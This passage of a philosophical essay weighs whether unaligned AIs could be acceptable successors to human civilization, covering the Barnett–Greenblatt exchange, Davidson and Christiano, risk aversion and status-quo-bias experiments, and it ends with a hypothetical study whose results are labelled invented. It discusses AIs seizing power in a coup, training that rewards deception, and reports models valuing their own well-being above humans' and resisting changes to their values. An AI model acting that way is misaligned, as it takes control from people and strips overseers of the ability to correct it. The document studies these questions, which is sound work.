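Barnett answered that every other way of making minds has similar faults. Evolution and upbringing also reward deception, and people often wouldn't do what they say they would do as world dictator. Humans can be ruthless about status and survival, and aliens probably would be too. These parallels are a good reason not to treat training that rewards deception as a problem unique to AIs, but they don't show whether the pressure to deceive is stronger for AIs.

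When Greenblatt asked for numbers, Barnett put unaligned AIs, meaning ones that don't share their makers' aims, at 15% of the value of aligned AIs if both arrived at once. Barnett hadn't thought much about the exact figures, which partly reflected a concern for people already alive, many of whom would be dead in a century. But 15% is well inside Greenblatt's range, so the charge of bias was mostly about why aliens should be valued so much more highly.

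Barnett returned to the subject in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, which attributes low estimates of that value partly to a stereotype. People picture an AI that turns everything into paperclips, or one with random, alien desires. Barnett had run a poll on Twitter and thought this picture probably explained much of why many effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can) expect so little of unaligned AIs. If that is right, their prior rests on a memorable example. One way to check is to ask people to list the AI-led futures they consider likely, value each one separately, and see whether the average is close to their original estimate.

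### What a seizure of power tells us

Greenblatt's two figures also apply to different events. His AIs have taken power illegally, in something like a coup, while his aliens have only waited for humans to hand it over. He stressed that the takeover condition mattered a lot, because a coup would suggest that the AI's makers had failed to give it the intended values. He expected to think better of AIs that did not take over. A fairer test of the supposed bias would compare aliens who invaded with AIs that staged a coup, or compare aliens and AIs that humans had freely chosen.

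People who have a low opinion of AI successors may be mixing voluntary handovers with seizures of power. Suppose they think a future led by AIs would be worth 80 if humans chose them and 20 if they seized power, and that one AI succession in three would be a seizure. Their prior is then two-thirds of 80 plus one-third of 20, or 60. But if the question is whether to hand over power voluntarily, they should start from 80. If the prior and the report are equally uncertain, the report they need falls from 140 to 120.

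In Tom Davidson's comparison of human and AI takeovers for Forethought, AI values are better on average but harder to predict. The comparison shows why AIs can still rank below humans when we consider only those who seize power. Suppose, for illustration, that human values average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, that AI values average 60 with a standard deviation of 30, and that only agents below 40 would seize power. The humans who seize power then average about 35 and the AIs about 22, because the wider spread of AI values includes more very bad cases.

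However, Davidson doesn't think a cut-off of this kind is quite the right model. Whether an agent seizes power probably depends more on how strongly it is disposed to cooperate and obey the law than on how good its long-term goals are. An AI with admirable goals might still take over to achieve them. A coup would therefore show that the AI's makers had failed to make it cooperative, but would be only moderate evidence that they had also failed to make it kind.

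Davidson also doubts that AIs would care about wholly alien things, because humans and AIs seem to learn many of the same broad concepts. He worries more about training on automated tasks, which might leave an AI wanting well-organized code, steady progress by the minute and no wasted effort. A universe shaped by those desires could be very efficient but contain little that anyone values. The risk would vary by industry, since companies would probably put more emphasis on kindness when training an AI counsellor than when training an AI that plans deliveries. Davidson suggests training AI software engineers in a virtual company with colleagues and customers, so that consideration for others is part of the job.

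If a coup is evidence against the values of the AIs who carry it out, it must also be evidence against the values of humans who do the same. Humans who overthrew a peaceful AI civilization would not be a random sample of humanity either. Someone who is reluctant to accept a usurper therefore shows a preference for humans only if they would forgive human usurpers more readily than AI ones with equally worrying records.

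### Changing places with another civilization

Greenblatt's high opinion of aliens came partly from an argument that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made in 2018. Christiano asked which AIs would be good successors even if they did not share our aims. He counted an AI as a good successor if we should put it in charge rather than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building an aligned AI. If the aligned AI would bring a future worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, that gamble is worth 90 on average. A good successor must also be worth at least 90, so it is held to the same standard as the alternative.

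Christiano began with the golden rule. He wants to help people who could never repay him, largely because he would want their help if their situations were reversed, and he feels much the same about aliens. He then imagined a strange way to build a successor. We would simulate an Earth-like planet until it evolved a civilization slightly less advanced than ours, then show that civilization the real world and put it in charge.

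If every civilization did this, each would give up one world and receive another, and none would have to risk extinction by building a dangerous AI. But a selfish civilization could accept a new world without giving up its old one. Christiano proposed testing the simulated civilization first and handing over our world only if it would have done the same in our position. If one civilization in ten passed, we would have to run about ten simulations.

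Readers also pointed out that a civilization inside our computers has less computing power than we do, so exact simulations could only pass control to smaller civilizations. We would have to use rougher predictions instead, and predicting what unfamiliar creatures would do with power might be as hard as aligning an AI. Christiano called the method hopelessly impractical, but he meant it to show that at least some successors with unfamiliar aims could deserve our trust.

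This argument is the closest anyone in this debate comes to a reversal test for whole civilizations. If we chose a rule knowing that we might be on either side of the exchange, it would not favor incumbents or humans. But the argument applies fully only to a successor in a position like ours. Christiano found it extremely compelling for a civilization drawn from the same range of possibilities that produced humanity, but he found the real situation with AI very confusing. A company's AI did not evolve on its own planet, and it may not know what it is like to wonder whether to hand over the world.

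Greenblatt said he was fairly willing to change places with aliens or dogs because they are in roughly our position, and that this reasoning applies less well to AIs. He could therefore rate aliens above AIs without being biased towards biology. Barnett could reply that an AI that has learned from nearly everything humans have written is more like us than any alien. Nobody has offered a convincing way to decide whether that resemblance matters more than being in a similar position.

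Christiano guessed that an unaligned AI that flourished on its own terms would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align it. He thought more reflection could move this estimate to zero or to over 90%. A prior so uncertain should count for little against good evidence about a particular AI, and it shouldn't be the main support for a high bar.

### What current models seem to value

Greenblatt and Barnett made their guesses when there was little direct evidence about what AIs valued. Researchers have since tried to measure it. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews a 2025 experiment in which larger language models had more consistent preferences. In some contexts, models valued their own well-being above that of humans. They also valued human lives unequally depending on where people lived, and larger models were more opposed to changes in their values. If AI rulers had these preferences,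 the prior should probably be lower, and their resistance to change would make any mistake last longer.

Other researchers doubt that the preferences are so orderly. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) found significant incoherence in even the most capable models, and more capable models did not seem to be more coherent. They think earlier researchers may have overstated their case. Models allowed to reason were less incoherent than models with reasoning switched off. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) nevertheless reports a "crystallized value core" in advanced models, drawing on 150,000 queries and a well-known international survey of human values. These results may be compatible, since many people give steady answers about whether they value fairness or tradition but contradict themselves when they have to trade one thing against another.

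This evidence suggests how much weight to give reports about individual AIs, though not whether the prior should be 60 or 90. *Institutional AI* cites a study of everyday moral dilemmas from an internet forum in which each model's answers were mostly consistent, but answers often differed between models. If AIs differ a lot, P is large, and a good study of one AI should move people further from their opinion of AIs in general. Doubling P in the original example raises w from a half to two-thirds, so a report of 120 is enough. Incoherence has the opposite effect, because a model that answers differently when the question changes slightly is hard to measure. Doubling E instead lowers w to a third and raises the required report to 180.

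All these figures assume that the report is as likely to be too low as too high. Christiano doubted this. He expected developers to make AIs that people find sympathetic, and imagined something like an automated PepsiCo that seemed more human than humans do, so that anyone who doubted it looked like a monster. If such an AI adds 20 points to its own report on average, people should subtract them, which raises the required report from 140 to 160. Humans also charm their examiners, so in the reversed case the AI incumbents should make the same deduction for human visitors who had practised seeming harmless.

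He also separated two questions that people tend to confuse when they sympathize with an AI: whether it deserves kind treatment because it can suffer, and whether it wants the right things for the universe. A yes to one doesn't imply a yes to the other. People who become convinced that an AI has feelings have a reason to treat it well, but they have learned little about how it would rule.

### A premium for risk

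People who have made all these corrections and trust the result might still prefer a safe future to a risky one with a higher expected value. Economists describe such people with a utility function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root.

If a person's utility is the square root of a future's value, a guaranteed future worth 100 has a utility of 10. An AI-led future with an even chance of being worth 0 or 400 has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 20, which is also 10. This person is indifferent between the two, though the risky future is worth 200 on average. They are in effect setting a bar of 200 for AIs, even without discounting optimistic forecasts or favoring humans or incumbents.

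The premium depends heavily on how far apart the possible outcomes are. If the AI-led future were equally likely to be worth 80 or 120, the same person would value it at about 99 and want a premium of only about 1 point. The large premium comes almost entirely from the chance of getting nothing. In an earlier example, two futures both averaged 60. The human-led one had an even chance of 100 or 20, and the AI-led one had a 60% chance of 100 and a 40% chance of nothing. A person with square-root utility would accept the AI-led future only if its chance of success rose to about 72%, which would raise its average value to about 72.

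There are arguments for and against judging the fate of civilization this way. A charity that funds a thousand projects can ignore the risk in each one, because good and bad luck will mostly cancel out. Civilization has only one future, so nothing will make up for a bad result. But the usual reason for avoiding financial risk doesn't apply here. A second million pounds does less for someone than the first, whereas units of value already measure how much good something does. If a future with four times as many happy people isn't four times as good, we should give it less than four times the value. The gamble that seemed to average 200 may then average much less, and that lower expected value will already account for part of the premium.

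The remaining conviction is that losing everything is especially bad, even when goodness is measured correctly. This view is respectable, and stipulating equal expected values doesn't remove it, though it does remove the discount. But the view is about risk, so it should apply to whoever brings the risk. People who dislike gambles should be just as reluctant to let unpredictable humans replace a stable AI civilization.

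### Which future is the gamble?

Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty includes unexpected gains as well as losses, so by itself it favours the status quo only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains. They add that vivid dangers come to mind more easily than vivid benefits, which may combine with loss aversion to produce an especially strong status quo bias. Most people can describe several ways for AI rule to go wrong, but far fewer could describe a wonderful AI civilization.

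This reply doesn't fully answer someone with square-root utility, who counts the gains but gives them less weight. Bostrom and Ord's other answer is that greater intelligence would create some risks but reduce others, such as pandemics and threats that nobody yet understands. Even people who care only about safety therefore have to compare the total risk with and without the change. The same is true of succession. Bentham's Bulldog mentions two dangers that human rulers might handle badly: small groups with weapons that could destroy a whole civilization, and crises that unfold faster than any person can decide what to do.

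The examples so far have treated human rule as certain to be worth 100, which is too generous. Christiano's alternative instead has a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of a future worth 100. Its expected value is 90, but a person with square-root utility would accept a future certain to be worth 81 in its place. If an AI successor were that dependable, a risk-averse person could therefore accept one worth less than the expected value of human rule. Such a successor would be hard to find today, because models differ so much and their answers are such a poor guide to what they would do with power. Still, the risk premium applies to whichever future is riskier, and that will not necessarily always be the AI-led one.

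People know human nature far better than they know the nature of any AI, which is the best reason to think human rule is safer. But that knowledge comes from humans who grew old, disagreed with each other and lacked the power to remake themselves, so it may be a poor guide to how humans with very advanced technology would behave. AIs might become more predictable than humans once people had chosen and tested one, because a copy could be much like the original, while every human generation brings new, untested rulers. At present, though, we don't know which AI we would be choosing.

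In the reversed case, the AIs would have a long record of governing and the humans would have none, so the AIs would be the safer choice. Someone concerned only with risk would want to keep the AIs, and would hold humans to a higher standard than a new AI much like the old ones. Someone who still felt safer with the humans should ask whether they know something about those particular humans that justifies this, or are simply more comfortable with their own kind.

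People could divide the future between humans and AIs, much as risk-averse investors spread their money. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a deal in which humans keep full control of the solar system while AIs decide what happens in most of the rest of space. Suppose instead that each side gets half of all resources, and that the human half is worth a certain 50 while the AI half has an even chance of being worth 0 or 200. The total is then either 50 or 250. A person with square-root utility would value this split as much as a certain 131 or so, compared with 100 for giving everything to either side.

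Under any such division, hostile AIs might take the humans' share too. If they would, the total is either 0 or 250, and the same person values the arrangement at only about 63, so they would do better to leave everything with the humans.

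## What experiments on reversed choices show

People may refuse AI succession out of loyalty to humans or distrust of what AIs value. They may also refuse it just because humans are in charge, and then give one of those better reasons when asked to explain. Finding out how common this is takes an experiment. Nobody seems to have tried the obvious experiment, in which AIs already run a civilization and people decide whether humans should replace them. But researchers have reversed many other choices, including one about leaving a simulated life, which has a lot in common with the question about AIs.

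### Choices about money and work

Samuelson and Zeckhauser's 1988 experiments, which included a question about how to invest a great-uncle's legacy, were the first controlled demonstration of status quo bias. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of their questions with two groups of just over 300 Americans. The questions were about dividing a road-safety budget, choosing the colour of a new car, investing the legacy and picking a college job. Some participants read a neutral version, while others were told that one of the four options was already in place.

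People favoured the existing option in three of the four questions. The odds of someone choosing a particular split of the safety budget were at least about two and a half times as high when it was the current policy as when another split was. The effect was weaker for the investments, and for two of them it could have been due to chance. Car colours showed no consistent effect, although Samuelson and Zeckhauser had found one for every colour.

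Xiao and colleagues suggest that people felt free to change the colour because they only had to tell the dealer and they knew exactly what they would get. A new job might mean moving house and making new friends, even if the question doesn't mention this. Some of the apparent bias may therefore be a sensible response to drawbacks of switching that the researchers had not ruled out. This can't explain all of it, because the bias also appeared when Samuelson and Zeckhauser told investors that switching would cost almost nothing. But a question about replacing a civilization leaves far more room for such worries than a question about a job.

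People show the same pattern in real life. In a 1993 study that Xiao and colleagues describe, drivers in Pennsylvania could lower their insurance premiums by giving up part of their right to sue, and 75% kept the full right. Drivers in New Jersey had to pay more to get the full right, and only 20% did. Like the two groups of Californian electricity customers, most drivers in each state kept the option they started with. Some probably did so because they never thought about the choice, which is a less likely explanation when an interviewer asks someone a direct question.

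Samuelson and Zeckhauser also applied their results to elections, estimating that an incumbent would beat a challenger by 59% to 41% if voters would have liked the two equally had neither been in office. This is the closest these studies come to an incumbency premium for rulers, but it is extrapolated from other kinds of choices.

They also described a small German town that had to move to make way for a mine. The authorities offered to pay for a new town and proposed several plans, and the residents picked one much like the old town, whose layout had developed over centuries. The residents may have chosen it out of status quo bias, or out of love for a particular place, which Cohen would have considered a good reason.

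Work by Eidelman and colleagues suggests another cause. People often assume, without thinking about it, that things are good because they exist or have existed for a long time. Someone who makes this assumption might read an incumbent civilization's stated value of 100 as 120 and demand 120 from any successor. They would appear to have an incumbency premium of 20, even though they think they are comparing the two futures only on their merits. In the reversed case, they would presumably be more generous to AIs who had ruled for a thousand years than to AIs who had ruled for ten.

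### Waking up in the experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they wanted. They would float in a tank with electrodes on their brains, convinced that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in. Many philosophers took this as a refutation of hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 84% of 79 students chose reality when asked Nozick's question.

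The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question. In his version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a visitor tells you that you have spent your whole life in an experience machine and offers to unplug you. Among students told nothing about their real life, 54% chose reality. That fell to 13% among those told they would wake up in a maximum-security prison, and was 50% among those told they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

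The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* contrasts the large majority who refuse Nozick's machine with the 13% who would leave it for prison. But people could prefer a pleasant illusion to prison without any status quo bias, so the 54% is a fairer comparison. It still implies a drop of 30 points. The Monaco result is the strangest, because half the students turned down a life that was both real and luxurious. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they have, whether or not it is virtual. De Brigard's later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), adds that risk aversion may also influence these decisions.

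The groups were small, with 24 students each according to Weijers (2018), *Experience Machine Experiments*, so any of the percentages could easily be off by 15 or 20 points. The main finding still seems to hold up. FORRT's online record of replications, *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, lists one attempt to repeat it, which succeeded.

The philosopher Basil Smith raised a harder problem in 2011, which is that students who left De Brigard's machine might lose everyone they knew. The same objection applies to a story that Weijers presents as an instance of Bostrom and Ord's reversal test in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2013). In the story, you learn that you have been living in a machine and take a pill to visit reality, where life is a little duller. Nearly all your friends and relatives are in machines of their own or don't exist, and your real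 father is not the man you know as Dad. Weijers reports that far more people choose the machine in this story than in Nozick's, but here choosing the machine also means going back to your family.

Weijers later tested how much relationships matter. Of 140 Americans who read about a machine much like Nozick's, 42% said they should enter it. Another 101 people read that all their friends and family had already gone into separate machines, and 68% of them said they should enter. The second group would lose contact with their friends and family whatever they chose, so staying out offered them little besides a real life. Much of people's apparent attachment to the status quo may therefore be attachment to their friends and family.

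The same could happen with AI succession. Someone may think of their own children when they imagine AIs replacing humans, but of strangers when they imagine humans replacing AIs. If they are more willing to accept the second change, the reason may be partiality.

### How much of the shift is status quo bias?

Weijers's student experiments also give a rough breakdown of what affects the choice. Only 16% of the students would enter Nozick's machine. Rewriting the story to remove distractions, such as the worry that life inside would hold no surprises, raised this by 16 points. Asking what a stranger should do, rather than what they should do themselves, added another 12. Weijers then gave the stranger a life already split equally between the machine and reality, so that neither was clearly the status quo. This added 12 more, bringing the total to about 55%. An earlier experiment with different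 students found almost the same difference from this last change, 60% against 48%.

On these figures, status quo bias explains 12 of the 40 points, or up to 24 if the same bias makes people more reluctant when choosing for themselves. Even 12 may be too high, because the last version also included the detail that Boris had enjoyed nearly all his best experiences in the machine. So when reversing or neutralizing a choice changes many answers, status quo bias may not account for most of the change.

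The 55% might still value reality, because the machine in Weijers's version offered a much more enjoyable life. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people, 73 said he should choose reality. Seven of the other eight gave explanations suggesting they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

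The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had anticipated this and found that only one of the 73 participants explained their choice by saying it made no difference. A forced choice still doesn't measure how strong a preference is, since someone who slightly prefers reality gives the same answer as someone who would sacrifice anything for it. Together, though, the two experiments suggest that most people care about reality and that about half would give it up for a much more enjoyable life. If people think about civilizations in the same way, they would still prefer a human one even if humans were not the incumbents, but a large enough gain could outweigh that preference.

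De Brigard's reversal also doesn't show which answer is wrong. Rowland points out that it makes the machine the status quo, so status quo bias remains but now favours the machine. A person who chooses reality in Nozick's story and the machine in De Brigard's has responded to the starting point, but either answer could be the one they would give without the bias. Similarly, if people liked AI rule more when they imagined AIs already in power, that wouldn't show that they had been unfair to AIs before. Bostrom and Ord concede that irrationality or bias is hard to prove, and they rely on the accumulated evidence of many studies.

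People also ignore the rules of thought experiments. About a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine rejected something the story stipulated. Other people worry that the machine will break down, though it is defined as working perfectly. Philosophers did no better than laypeople in a 2018 study by Löhr, where such failures of imagination affected 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople who did. Anyone who stipulates that an AI-led future would be as good as a human-led one should expect many people, including professional philosophers, not to believe it.

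The form of the technology also affects people's choices. When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill, the share of people choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. Unlike the machine, the pill leaves people in the real world and changes only how they feel. But some of the increase may have come from people being more familiar with pills than with such machines. People might likewise be more open to a successor if they read about its character and way of life before learning that it was an AI.

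### Swapping one life for another

Nearly all these questions are about what would be good for one person. Whether AIs should replace humans is a moral question about what may happen to everyone, and people may treat the status quo differently when others stand to lose.

*Switching Away from Utilitarianism* describes an experiment on this point in which 100 participants each read one of two stories about a runaway trolley. In one story, the trolley was heading for a person, and someone could switch it to a track with a different person on it. Only 22% thought it acceptable to switch. In the other, each track had a painting on it instead of a person, and 60% thought switching was acceptable.

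So people are especially unwilling to make one person suffer in place of another when nothing is gained by it, beyond any general dislike of interfering. They would presumably refuse to divert the trolley whichever of the two it was heading for, much as some people refuse both swaps between civilizations of equal value. But they would refuse because they think nobody should redirect a harm onto someone else for no benefit, which is hardly an irrational preference for the status quo.

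This also suggests one reason people might give AI incumbents a smaller premium than human ones. Someone who thinks of AIs as objects may see replacing them as more like running over a painting.

### Surveys about AI

Opinion polls show that many people fear AI, but they are weak evidence of whether people would accept a good AI successor. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Someone who expects AIs to kill everyone gives an AI-led future a very low value, and can reject it without holding AIs to a higher standard than humans.

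The Blue Rose Research poll that Teslo reports comes closer, because it asked Americans about AI utopias rather than disasters. But people may dislike a utopia because they think it would be a bad place to live or because they distrust the companies promising it. Respondents in both polls also live in a world that humans run, so their answers don't show whether they favor humans or whoever is already in charge.

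The *Substratism* studies found low moral concern for AIs, which is better evidence of a preference for humans. But people can care less about AIs' welfare than about humans' without thinking that AIs would govern badly.

*Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* makes a more historical argument that status quo bias probably explains part of the public's dislike of drugs and devices that improve thinking. Some countries once banned coffee, a mild drug of this kind, but people later accepted it. Opposition to AI rule might fade in the same way, but that would not show that the early opponents were wrong, because people can get used to bad arrangements too.

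### A study of who should inherit the future

An experiment could measure the incumbency premium s and the human preference h directly by varying the incumbent, the successor and how much better the successor's future would be. It should include cases in which humans replace humans and AIs replace AIs. The successor is then the same kind of being as the incumbent, so h plays no part and people's answers measure only s.

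Few participants would understand a future "worth 100", so the researchers could say instead that the incumbent civilization will flourish for another 10,000 years, and that the successor would flourish for 8,000, 10,000, 13,000, 16,000 or 20,000 years, with equally many individuals living equally good lives. Each participant would judge only one case, so that nobody could adjust a second answer to match the first. With four pairs of civilizations, five lengths of time and 100 people for each combination, the study would need 2,000 people. The researchers would then estimate, for each pair, how long the successor would have to flourish for half the participants to accept it.

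Suppose they got the following invented results, with 10,000 years counted as 100.

| Incumbent | Successor | Value at which half accept | In symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | AIs | 150 | 100 + s₁ + h |
| Humans | Other humans | 130 | 100 + s₁ |
| AIs | Humans | 90 | 100 + s₂ − h |
| AIs | Other AIs | 110 | 100 + s₂ |

The premium is 30 for human incumbents (second row) and 10 for AI incumbents (fourth row). Subtracting the second row from the first gives a human preference of 20, as does subtracting the third from the fourth. Different results would have meant that people were not simply adding one preference to the other. Researchers who had asked only about the first and third cases, and assumed a single premium, would have calculated s = 20 and h = 30, overstating the preference for humans and missing the extra protection for humans already in charge.

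Averages could hide a split between people who care a great deal about human rule and people who don't care at all, so some participants should judge the other cases after giving their first answer. All participants should also say how good they expect each future to be. If people read that an AI civilization would flourish for 15,000 years but expect only 10,000, the researchers should use 10,000. Otherwise, they will record distrust of AIs as a preference for humans.

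Setting some of the cases on a distant planet would help, because participants might be less attached to human rule if their own families were not at stake. Weijers's students were similarly less likely to choose reality for a stranger than for themselves.

Even a reliable estimate of s would not show that the premium was irrational. The researchers could test this by removing the good reasons for it one at a time. Some participants would read that nobody would die or lose their home, others that the change would also cost nothing, and others that the old rulers could return whenever they wished. If the premium for human incumbents fell from 30 to 5, most of it was a response to those reasons. If it stayed at 30, status quo bias would be a more likely explanation, though people might still be protecting a civilization they valued for its own sake. A final version could describe incumbents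 who had arrived the week before and had built nothing. If participants demanded just as large a margin for those incumbents, it would be hard to explain the premium as a wish to protect something they valued.
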